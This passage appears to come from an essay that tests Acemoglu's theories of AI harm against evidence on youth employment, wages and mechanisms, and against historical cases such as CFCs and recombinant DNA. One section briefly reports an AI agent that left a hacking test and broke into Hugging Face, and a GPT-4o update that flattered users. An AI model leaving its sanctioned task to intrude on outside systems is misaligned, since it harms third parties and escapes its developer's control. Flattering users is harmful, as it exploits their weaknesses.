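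Mechanisms do seem useful for spotting absurd results. In 2000, a researcher arranged prayers for a random half of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The patients who received the prayers had significantly shorter hospital stays, even though those stays had ended years before anyone prayed for them. Most people would reject this result because causes don't work backwards in time. Howick replies that the study was also weak evidence even if we ignore the mechanism. Mortality was similar in both groups, the differences in length of stay were tiny, and a researcher who compares enough outcomes will find some that differ by chance.

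Even together, a plausible mechanism and a correlation don't guarantee the right answer. Doctors once believed that hormone replacement therapy protected older women from heart disease. Oestrogen seemed to reduce fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. In a 1987 study of 2,656 women who took hormones and 3,437 who did not, the women on hormones had lower death rates from almost everything except cancer. But in 2002 a large randomised trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women who took the hormones.

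In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which the treatment could hardly have prevented. This was a warning, because the two groups evidently differed in ways that had nothing to do with hormones. Some researchers now think the treatment may protect the hearts of women in their fifties but not those of older women, though others dispute this.

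Howick concludes that mechanistic reasoning can count as evidence if the chain from the treatment to the outcome patients care about has no important gaps, and if the reasoning allows for how complicated and unpredictable the body is. Besides describing the mechanism, someone has to work out what would happen at each step if doctors intervened.

Howick's conditions are sensible, but it is hard to know when a chain has no gaps, because the missing step is often one that nobody has thought of. He also relies heavily on cases in which trials overturned mechanisms, and he acknowledges that it is circular to assume in each case that the trial was right. His preference for trials offers little guidance on harms that nobody can study in a trial, such as damage to democratic politics.

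### When an agency acts on mechanisms

A public body can use mechanisms as evidence of harm without treating every plausible one as proof. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, groups chemicals and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1, the highest, is for agents that cause cancer in humans.

In 1994 the agency put ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, into Group 1. Studies of exposed workers provided only limited evidence that the gas causes cancer. But it caused cancer in animals and reacted directly with DNA, and exposed workers had more chromosome damage than usual in their blood cells. The agency judged that these findings together were strong enough for the highest group.

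Evidence about mechanisms can also lower a classification. The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, so the agency originally listed it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It withdrew that classification in 1999, after researchers found that the tumours came from a process that depends on the composition of rats' urine and would not occur in people.

The agency's mechanistic evidence for ethylene oxide was stronger than what Acemoglu has for most of his harms. Researchers had no clear evidence of the final effect in humans, but they had observed several of the steps leading to it, including some in humans. In the data market, researchers can observe the correlation between users, but the value people put on their privacy, which is crucial, is an assumption.

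Putting something in Group 1 also means only that it can cause cancer, not that it causes much cancer at the doses people receive. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous. A government still has to estimate the size of the risk before it decides what to restrict.

### When a good mechanism killed patients

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts then produce many extra, irregular beats. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. They reasoned that because irregular beats can lead to a fatal rhythm, suppressing them should save lives.

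The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987, tested this. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to receive the drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

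This case is troubling because the researchers had evidence for both steps. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and patients with more of those beats were more likely to die. But the second finding was only a correlation, so it did not show that removing the beats would remove the danger. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. Nobody could have found the drugs' net effect on survival by studying the suppression of irregular beats more carefully.

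The trial gives both sides in debates about AI a reason for caution. A harm may fail to appear because something offsets it, and a safeguard that works as intended can still do damage in another way. For example, a rule that reduced how much personal data companies shared could make it harder for small firms to compete with a platform that already had plenty. Evidence that a rule changes what it targets is therefore not enough to show that it reduces harm.

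### How a theory can go wrong

In Acemoglu's account, automation affects wages in two opposing ways. The displacement effect pushes wages down because machines take over tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect pushes wages up because automation makes production cheaper, which increases demand for workers in other tasks. If displacement lowers wages by 2%, a productivity effect of 3% would leave them about 1% higher, while one of only 0.5% would leave them about 1.5% lower.

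In Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, automation always reduces labour's share of national income, but it can raise or lower wages. Wages are most likely to fall when the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, a case the two economists call "so-so technologies". The predicted fall in labour's share is therefore not proof that AI will make workers poorer.

In other models, the conclusion depends on a number that the modeller is free to choose. One of Acemoglu's models concerns the worry that people will lose judgment as machines take over their decisions. Producing something requires two tasks in equal amounts. Each worker has two hours, spends one on each task, and produces one unit. AI can then do one of the tasks at a cost of c per unit, so the worker spends both hours on the other. But workers who do only one task get worse at it, by a proportion β. Output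 per worker, after paying for the AI, becomes

2(1 − β)(1 − c).

Let c be 0.4. Output then rises from 1 to 1.2 if β is zero, but falls to 0.96 if β is 0.2. It drops below 1 once the loss of skill exceeds about 17%. An optimist could assume that people improve when they specialise, set β at −0.1, and get an output of 1.32. All three versions are equally consistent, so we can't choose between them by algebra alone.

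If an economist can always build a model in which AI does harm, the existence of such a model is not much evidence that AI will do that harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that economists could produce a plausible model for 90% of the harms that are real and 60% of those that are not. Producing a model would then raise the chance that a harm is real from 20% to only 27%. If researchers could find separate evidence for each step in the model for 80% of the real harms and only 20% of the others, finding it would raise the chance from 20% to 50%.

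Sugden offers some protection against models that economists have built to reach a chosen conclusion. He asks whether the assumptions fit together naturally. He is suspicious of a model in which people are highly rational in one part and follow rough rules in another, because the mixture suggests that the assumptions were "cobbled together to generate predetermined results".

In Acemoglu's model of behavioural manipulation, consumers before AI estimate perfectly well how likely a product is to be worse than it first seems. After AI arrives, they do not realise that the platform can now predict which bad products will please them at first, so they overpay. Sugden warns about this kind of mixture of perfect estimation and error, and the harm in the model depends on it. Acemoglu defends it on the grounds that people learned from long experience with the old market and will not immediately understand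 the new one. That is a fair reason to expect the harm at first, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, unless the platforms' methods keep changing faster than consumers can learn.

Unrealistic assumptions are not always a problem. Sugden points out that nothing important in Schelling's result seems to depend on the squares being square. But somebody has to check which assumptions the result depends on, because a reader cannot tell from how unrealistic they look.

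### Testing a theory of harm

Readers can ask whether anyone has observed each link separately. For the loss of judgment, researchers could give some workers an AI system for part of their job and see whether they became worse at the part they still did themselves. That would measure β without waiting for whole professions to change. Chemists similarly studied ozone-destroying reactions in the laboratory before anyone had observed serious damage to the ozone layer. CAST gives readers reason to ask also whether the evidence for each link comes from an intervention or only from a correlation, and whether the cause could affect the outcome by another route.

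Changing the assumptions also helps show which ones matter. If the noise in the data market has a variance of 4 instead of 1, and Ben's privacy is again worth 3, the loss falls from 0.56 to 0.22. The noise affects the size of the harm but not whether it exists. What Anna and Ben expect of each other also matters less than it seems to. In the case where both sell, the platform could pay Anna 0.25, which is enough for her to sell regardless of what Ben does. Ben would then sell for 0.27 as before, and society would still gain 0.19.

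The assumption that users don't benefit from each other's data matters more. A navigation app, for example, can use one driver's location to warn others about a traffic jam. If Ben's privacy is worth 3, the loss disappears when each unit of information about one user benefits the other by about 0.62. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore measure these benefits before putting much effort into the noise.

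Finally, a theory is more useful if it predicts something that might not happen. The claim that AI may harm privacy is compatible with almost any data, but Acemoglu's model implies that people should accept less for their data when they believe that others like them have already sold theirs. In the example where Ben's privacy is worth 1.2, he would want at least 0.60 for his data if Anna had not sold hers, but only 0.27 if she had.

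Researchers could offer to buy data from a large group of people and tell a random half, truthfully, how many similar people had already agreed. If this didn't change the prices people asked, it would count against Acemoglu's explanation of why data are cheap. But it would not show that their privacy was safe, because one person's data would still reveal a lot about similar people, even if those people ignored this when setting their prices.

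## Which of the harms predicted in 2021 have been observed?

Acemoglu published his essay more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is now some evidence to check his predictions against. They are hard to score because he gave no dates or sizes. For instance, he wrote that AI might displace workers, but not how many or how soon. Checking them also requires separate evidence that a harm has occurred, that AI caused it, and that it is hard to reverse.

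By 2021, a study that Acemoglu wrote with David Autor and others had found that AI activity in American workplaces accelerated only after 2016, and that the workplaces that adopted AI hired fewer people. He said this was consistent with his theory but did not prove it. Most newer studies concern generative AI, which few people used when he was writing, so they can test his mechanisms, but on a somewhat different technology from the one he had in mind.

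### Fewer first jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for a sample of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how well language models could do their tasks, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

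There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 for every 100 at the start, rather than 110). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

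Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

A 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. In November 2022, roughly 57 of every 100 young workers were in exposed occupations. If five of those 57 worked in less exposed occupations instead, exposed employment would fall by 9% and other employment would rise by 12%. The gap would be 18%, although all 100 still had jobs.

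The real figures are close to this. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, while employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. But workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if the whole shortfall in exposed occupations were a net loss of jobs, it would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

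The sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the American economy accurately, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller divergence in national surveys. However, *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports a similar pattern in government records that match workers to their employers. It compares industries within each state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

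### No jump in graduate unemployment

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the US government's monthly survey of households. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

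Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but are not looking for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate. Even with them included, Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant rise in the rate in 2026, although this doesn't rule out a small one.

These results are compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who hoped to become a software developer but now works in a warehouse still counts as employed, and nobody in the example of 100 young workers became unemployed. Some people may still be doing work they like less or that makes little use of their degree. The evidence therefore counts against a sudden wave of graduate unemployment, but not against a change in the jobs young people can get.

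What displaced workers do next also matters to Acemoglu's theory. In one version of his model, wages cannot fall below a certain floor. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour and a machine could do the same work for $19. The firm saves $1 an hour by using the machine. If the worker then has nothing useful to do, society is $19 worse off, because it has paid for the machine and gets no extra output. If the worker finds another job and produces $15 an hour there, society loses only $4. If the worker finds that job and the machine costs only $10, society gains $5.

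Most young people are still working somewhere, which suggests a smaller loss than mass unemployment would cause. The employment figures alone cannot show whether there was an overall loss, because they don't include what firms gained from AI.

### Remote work as the cause

The timing of the decline casts doubt on AI as its cause. *You're (not) Hired* reports an immediate drop in hiring, although firms would presumably have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites American and British research in which the hiring of exposed young workers began to weaken in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only about a month.

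Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers may have mistaken the effects of working from home for the effects of AI. Young employees need supervision, and they learn by watching and asking colleagues. Both are harder at a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Natalia Emanuel and others, in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their work.

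A made-up example shows how this could discourage hiring. A junior employee does work worth $80,000 a year, earns $45,000, and takes up 20% of the time of a senior colleague whose work is worth $150,000 a year. That time costs the firm $30,000, so it gains $5,000. If remote work raises the share of the senior's time spent on supervision to 30%, the cost rises to $45,000 and the firm loses $10,000, even though the junior is as productive as before. The firm might still hire juniors in the hope that they will become valuable later, but it has less reason to if they also learn more slowly.

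AI and remote work affect many of the same people, because both suit jobs done at a computer. On Lambert and Schindler's measures, the rank correlation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work is 0.77. For example, financial analysts score high on remote work and construction carpenters score low.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered exposure to AI or exposure to remote work alone, a large increase (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of four to five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

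The first method could mislead. Suppose remote work alone reduces the juniors' share by 5 points and AI has no effect. If the correlation between the two exposures is 0.77, a researcher who looks only at AI will find a fall of 0.77 × 5, or about 3.9 points. Similarly, if AI were the real cause, a researcher who looked only at remote work would find that it seemed responsible, so the argument depends on the joint estimate.

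Joint estimates tend to attribute too much of the effect to whichever cause researchers have measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and found that the errors in the AI measure would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But those simulations covered only random errors. The main AI measure rates what language models could do, and firms may be using them in ways that differ systematically from those ratings. Lambert and Schindler also tried other measures of exposure and got similar results, which reduces this worry.

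They also have more direct evidence about remote work. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than otherwise similar firms. Fairlie and Wu looked at occupations in 2026 and found some evidence that graduate unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

### Can remote work explain the whole gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using only firms that appear in the records from January 2018 onwards. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

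| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change in employment | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for remote work hardly changes the estimate. This does not necessarily contradict Lambert and Schindler, who measured something different. They looked at the juniors' share of new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs. If a firm that usually hires ten juniors and ten experienced workers cuts both to five, the juniors' share stays at one half. But only half as many young people get a first job, while most experienced workers already have jobs.

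AI could therefore reduce hiring at every level and still do most of its harm to young people. Some evidence supports this. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Ando and colleagues, using data from 110 economies, found that job advertisements fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, after ChatGPT appeared. The fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

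Adjusting for education changes the estimate much more than adjusting for remote work does. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, so a weak market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But AI may be replacing the kind of formal knowledge that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among jobs that do not require a degree, which makes it less likely that the graduate market explains the whole divergence.

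The estimate with all three adjustments is the hardest to interpret because its range includes both a small positive effect and a fall larger than the one in the unadjusted comparison. The data are too weak to separate several causes that affect the same occupations, so this estimate is not evidence that AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two further arguments that AI is the cause. First, the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and when remote work was no longer new. Second, the gap was largest where people used AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, a finding that draws on Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in this automating use.

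Using AI to assist people had no such effect on young workers, and was associated with slightly higher employment growth among those over 40. This resembles Acemoglu's distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say remote work would not produce this pattern. They are only partly right, because remote work should also hurt younger workers more than older ones. But there is no obvious reason for remote work to do the most damage in occupations where people ask Claude to finish the task.

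Their data also show that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, so the later fall is not just a return to normal. But if the earlier divergence had causes unrelated to AI, the later one could too.

Remote work probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring up to 2025. It explains less well why the decline has widened since then, and AI may be responsible for part of that. Acemoglu may have been right about the direction of the effect on young workers in exposed occupations. If his prediction is taken to mean that AI would soon put large numbers of people out of work, it has so far overstated the effect.

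### What firms do when they use AI

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to compare firms that use it with firms that don't. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew 12% in the two years after the firms adopted AI.

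That is the opposite of what Acemoglu and his co-authors found in workplaces that adopted AI before ChatGPT. It is also weak evidence that AI creates entry-level jobs, because a growing firm often buys new software and hires more people in the same year, even if the software did not cause the hiring.

Successful adopters may also take business from others. Suppose one firm uses AI to win customers and increases its junior staff from 100 to 112, while a rival loses those customers and cuts its junior staff from 100 to 80. A study of only adopters would find 12% growth in junior jobs, but the two firms together would have eight fewer. The trial in the job-application example had the same limitation.

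Rost and Stephany avoided the first of these problems by running an experiment. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. A random half read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, and the others read that it required professional judgment and independent problem-solving. All then said how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

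Managers who read about the complex work were less willing to use AI, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also thought it slightly more important that people check the results. So whether firms replace juniors seems to depend on what the juniors do. Acemoglu's theory implies this too, because in his models machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations.

The experiment measured intentions, and it varied the work while keeping AI the same, so it cannot show how many people firms have not hired because of AI. The managers may know their own plans well, since most people who answer this survey are chief executives or board members, and two thirds of these respondents used AI at least several times a week. But they were answering about an imaginary vacancy, so they did not risk losing customers if the AI made mistakes.

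Before the experiment, the managers also predicted how AI would affect their real hiring over the next two years. They expected to hire fewer juniors and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had expected them to plan for less hiring of juniors but more hiring of experienced staff. The managers' predictions count against the idea that AI will at least increase demand for experienced people to supervise it.

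### Pay and bargaining power

Acemoglu's theory makes no firm prediction about whether AI raises or lowers wages, because displacement pushes them down while higher productivity pushes them up. He worried that wages would fall, and the evidence so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted how many people they employed but not employees' base pay.

That result fits the version of his model with a wage floor, in which automation reduces employment because pay cannot fall. Junior professionals usually earn well above the legal minimum wage, but a firm with fixed pay scales may still find it easier to hire fewer of them than to offer lower pay.

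Researchers disagree about whether AI has lowered pay. Lambert and Schindler describe a 2025 analysis by Azar and colleagues, who estimated that average wages fell by 4.5% in firms exposed to AI and starting wages for junior positions fell by 6.3%. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who matched Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. According to Temple University (2026), its economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

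The Danish result is particularly useful because it is based on what workers said they used. An occupation may be rated as highly exposed even though few of its members have ever used a chatbot. But many workers' pay changes only once a year or when they change jobs, so a study that ends after two years might miss a slow effect.

Acemoglu also suggested that employers might hold down pay by threatening to replace workers with AI, without actually adopting it. This could happen even in an occupation where employment looks healthy. If the threat worked, pay should grow more slowly in exposed occupations than elsewhere, including at firms that never adopt AI. The stable basic pay in the ADP data is some evidence against a large effect so far, but it is weak evidence about bonuses or working conditions.

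He predicted that closer monitoring would hold down pay, but it could also help some workers. If remote work has made juniors too expensive to supervise, AI that makes supervision cheaper could lead firms to hire more of them. The same software might reduce a warehouse worker's pay and help a remote trainee get a job, so researchers who study only one kind of workplace could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

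### A missed first job

Young people who miss a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors may suffer a partly irreversible harm, even if those firms start hiring again the next year and the job market recovers completely. Lambert and Schindler cite research on the lasting damage to people who start their careers in a weak labour market.

This could also harm the firms. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks on which juniors used to learn. Suppose a firm needs ten juniors a year but hires only eight for five years. It will later be short of about ten experienced people, and any extra juniors it hires then would need a decade to fill the gap. One firm could recruit from its rivals, but not if they had also hired too few juniors.

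Acemoglu argued that people may lose judgment when they hand tasks to machines. He compared this to arithmetic, which schools still teach even though calculators are much better at it, because children who never learned it might struggle with other kinds of mathematical reasoning. His argument can be extended to juniors whom nobody hires, who may never learn the skills that experienced workers risk forgetting when they rely on AI.

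The hiring studies do not measure judgment, so they cannot show whether this is happening. It also may not matter for every skill. If AI eventually does senior work too, firms will need fewer experienced people, and hiring fewer juniors will be a smaller problem for them. It will be no smaller a problem for the people who would have had those junior jobs.

The harm should be easier to repair if remote work caused it than if AI did. Lambert and Schindler point to research by Aksoy and colleagues in which one office day a month made employees more productive than working entirely from home. They expect better management to solve much of the problem, and say that more drastic remedies would be needed if AI were the cause. A government that restricted AI to restore jobs lost to remote work would restore very few of them and would still bear the downsides of the restriction.

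### When the cause is easier to find

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, is a rare case in which the cause was clear. In the labour market, economists have to separate the effects of AI from those of a pandemic or a rise in interest rates.

The update also bears on Acemoglu's prediction about manipulation, though only loosely. His prediction concerns platforms that detect a weakness in their customers and use it to sell them something. He gives examples that he calls anecdotal, including the American retailer Target, which worked out which customers were pregnant and sent them hidden advertisements for baby products. OpenAI had no product to sell by flattering people. The case shows that a chatbot can exploit a human weakness without anyone intending it, but not that companies are using AI to push people into bad purchases.

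The causes of political effects are harder to identify. To support his argument, Acemoglu cites research by Levy in which algorithms showed people more news that agreed with their views, and research by Vosoughi and colleagues in which false stories spread further and faster on social media than true ones. Neither finding is enough to show that algorithms made a country more divided, because people also choose their own friends and share stories they like.

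His model of echo chambers makes the more distinctive prediction that a platform that profits from sharing will keep left-wing and right-wing users apart when many stories are unreliable, and mix them when most are reliable. Users are likely to share a doubtful story if their audience already agrees with it, because nobody will embarrass them by pointing out that it is false. A reliable story can spread on both sides. Researchers with access to a platform's ranking system could check whether it separated users more as the quality of the news fell. If it did, users' own choice of friends would be a less convincing explanation for the separation.

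Acemoglu's prediction that surveillance would lead to fewer protests, and so to fewer concessions, is hard to test because expected protests can also lead to surveillance. A government is likely to buy more cameras where it already expects trouble. A simple comparison might then find more protests in cities with more surveillance, even if the cameras prevented some. A fall in protests would also be ambiguous, because people protest less when they are satisfied as well as when they are afraid. To confirm the whole prediction, researchers would also need evidence that concessions fell.

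### The danger he played down

Acemoglu thought fears of superhuman machines turning against people were "somewhat overblown" and wrote that they often distracted from the nearer problems created by AI. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an event relevant to both claims.

The incident weakens the second part. He contrasted misaligned machines, whose goals conflict with people's, with the problems AI was already causing. An AI system has now harmed an outside company by doing something its developer did not want, so misalignment is one of the nearer problems.

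The incident is much weaker evidence about whether the larger fear is overblown. Breaking into a company's computers falls far short of permanently escaping human control, and it does not require an AI that is better than people at everything. The agent was also taking a test of its hacking ability, which makes it less surprising that it hacked something, though not that it left the test to do so.

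Someone who already thought a catastrophe likely will see the incident as an early example, while someone who thought it very unlikely can reply that people discovered the break-in and could investigate it. Both should take the risk somewhat more seriously, because an incident of this kind is more likely if AI is hard to control than if it is easy, but a single case cannot show how much more seriously. It would help to know whether these incidents become more common as models improve, after allowing for the growing number of agents and the greater effort companies now put into looking for such incidents.

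The employment studies do not test Acemoglu's predictions about personalised prices, echo chambers, surveillance or the monitoring of workers. The table therefore has no verdict on those predictions, though other studies may have tested them.

| Prediction or fear | What people have observed | Did AI cause it? | Is it irreversible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI puts large numbers of people out of work | Employment grew, even in the most exposed fifth of American occupations | No such harm to explain | No such harm to reverse | Not seen by mid-2026 |
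| AI reduces demand for workers whose tasks it can do | Young workers in exposed occupations are 19% behind their peers | Partly, at most; remote work and education are rival explanations | Firms can hire again, but people who missed a first job may not catch up | Disputed |
| Firms use AI instead of hiring people | German managers were more willing to do this for standardised work | The managers expect it to reduce their hiring | Unknown | Seen only in an experiment, as an intention |
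| AI pushes wages down | Basic pay was stable in American payroll records, but one analysis found lower starting pay | Unclear | Unknown | Disputed |
| AI exploits people's weaknesses | A version of GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged impulsive decisions | Yes | OpenAI restored the old model in days, but could not undo users' decisions | A related harm seen in use |
| AI acts against its developer's wishes | An agent left a test and broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear | Seen in use, in one company's systems |
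| Superhuman machines turn against people | Nothing on this scale | No such harm to explain | It probably would be | Not seen |

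## How did earlier decisions based on theory turn out?

Governments and scientists have often had to decide how to respond to harms nobody had yet observed. Sometimes they acted and the harm was real, sometimes they waited too long, and sometimes the danger never came. Whether they decided well depends as much on what they knew at the time as on the outcome, since it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

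### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and toxic. By 1968, annual sales of spray cans powered by CFCs had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described how these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down in the lower atmosphere. They drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then reacts in two steps:

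Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule and the second releases the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed CFCs destroying the ozone layer, but there was evidence for several steps in the theory. Chemists had measured the speed of the reactions in laboratories. Other researchers had found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, in a total amount roughly equal to all that industry had ever produced, which suggested that very little was disappearing.

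The same figures implied that the harm would be slow to reverse. At the time, the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. If a molecule lasts 100 years on average (Molina and Rowland estimated 40 to 150), steady production eventually builds up 100 years' worth, 20 times the amount in the atmosphere then. If all production stopped at that point, 61% of the gas would still be there after 50 years. Molina and Rowland also warned that because CFCs take time to rise into the stratosphere, any damage people observed would probably get worse for a while, whatever they did.

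In 1978, the United States banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans, before anyone had detected an ozone loss that they could blame on CFCs. A small loss would have been hard to spot because the amount of ozone varies considerably with latitude and season, as the station records in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) show. The theory also seemed to become less alarming for a time. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Research Council cut its estimate of the eventual global loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%.

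In 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each spring had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The models had not predicted such a large loss. They included only reactions between gases, although Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974 that almost nobody knew how chlorine would react on the surface of particles. Such reactions, on icy clouds above Antarctica, turned out to be the main cause of the loss. Molina and Rowland's theory was right about the direction of the effect, but a gap they had identified themselves led others to underestimate its size.

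*This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) records that concern about ozone led to an international convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on CFC emissions in September 1987. Governments agreed to the protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It originally required industrial countries to halve production of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Rowland (1996), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, reported that concentrations of some CFCs had already peaked, but still expected large ozone losses over Antarctica until the mid-21st century.

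The American ban came seven years before the report of the hole, so it is an example of successful action on theory, though a limited one. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in spray cans fairly cheaply with pumps or other gases, and the ban did not cover refrigerators. World CFC production began to grow again in the 1980s as other uses expanded. The United States gave up an inessential use on the basis of theory, but governments agreed to give up the valuable uses only after scientists had observed severe damage.

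### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the technique might turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or caused cancer. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

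About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. In *Money and murder*, Cobb (2025) describes the researchers as excited by the technique but terrified of accidentally creating diseases. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall that there were few data to go on. Despite objections from some prominent participants, the meeting concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that prohibited some experiments and required others to use special laboratories or microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

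Officials loosened the rules as researchers learned more about the modified organisms. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and pupils at good high schools were doing some of them. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health.

That is strong evidence that the average experiment is safe. If each of 100 million experiments had carried a one-in-ten-million risk of a documented hazard, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The lack of documented hazards is much weaker evidence about the experiments that the early guidelines prohibited, and it does not cover deliberate attempts to make a dangerous organism. The meeting left biological warfare off its agenda.

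Berg and Singer accept that the people who saw no risk were right. In that sense the alarm was false, but acting on it was fairly cheap. The moratorium lasted seven months, during which scientists could assess the danger, and the later rules allowed for relaxation. (Berg and Singer helped to organise the meeting, so they are not neutral judges of it.)

The relaxation was also incomplete. Berg and Singer complain that genetically engineered plants still faced stricter requirements than plants from traditional breeding, even though breeders often know less about the genetic changes they make. A temporary precaution can create separate rules that officials keep long after the original fear has faded.

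### Leaded petrol

Collingridge used lead in petrol as an example of something nobody could have predicted in 1908, but by 1925 someone had predicted it. General Motors researchers had discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens fell ill. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

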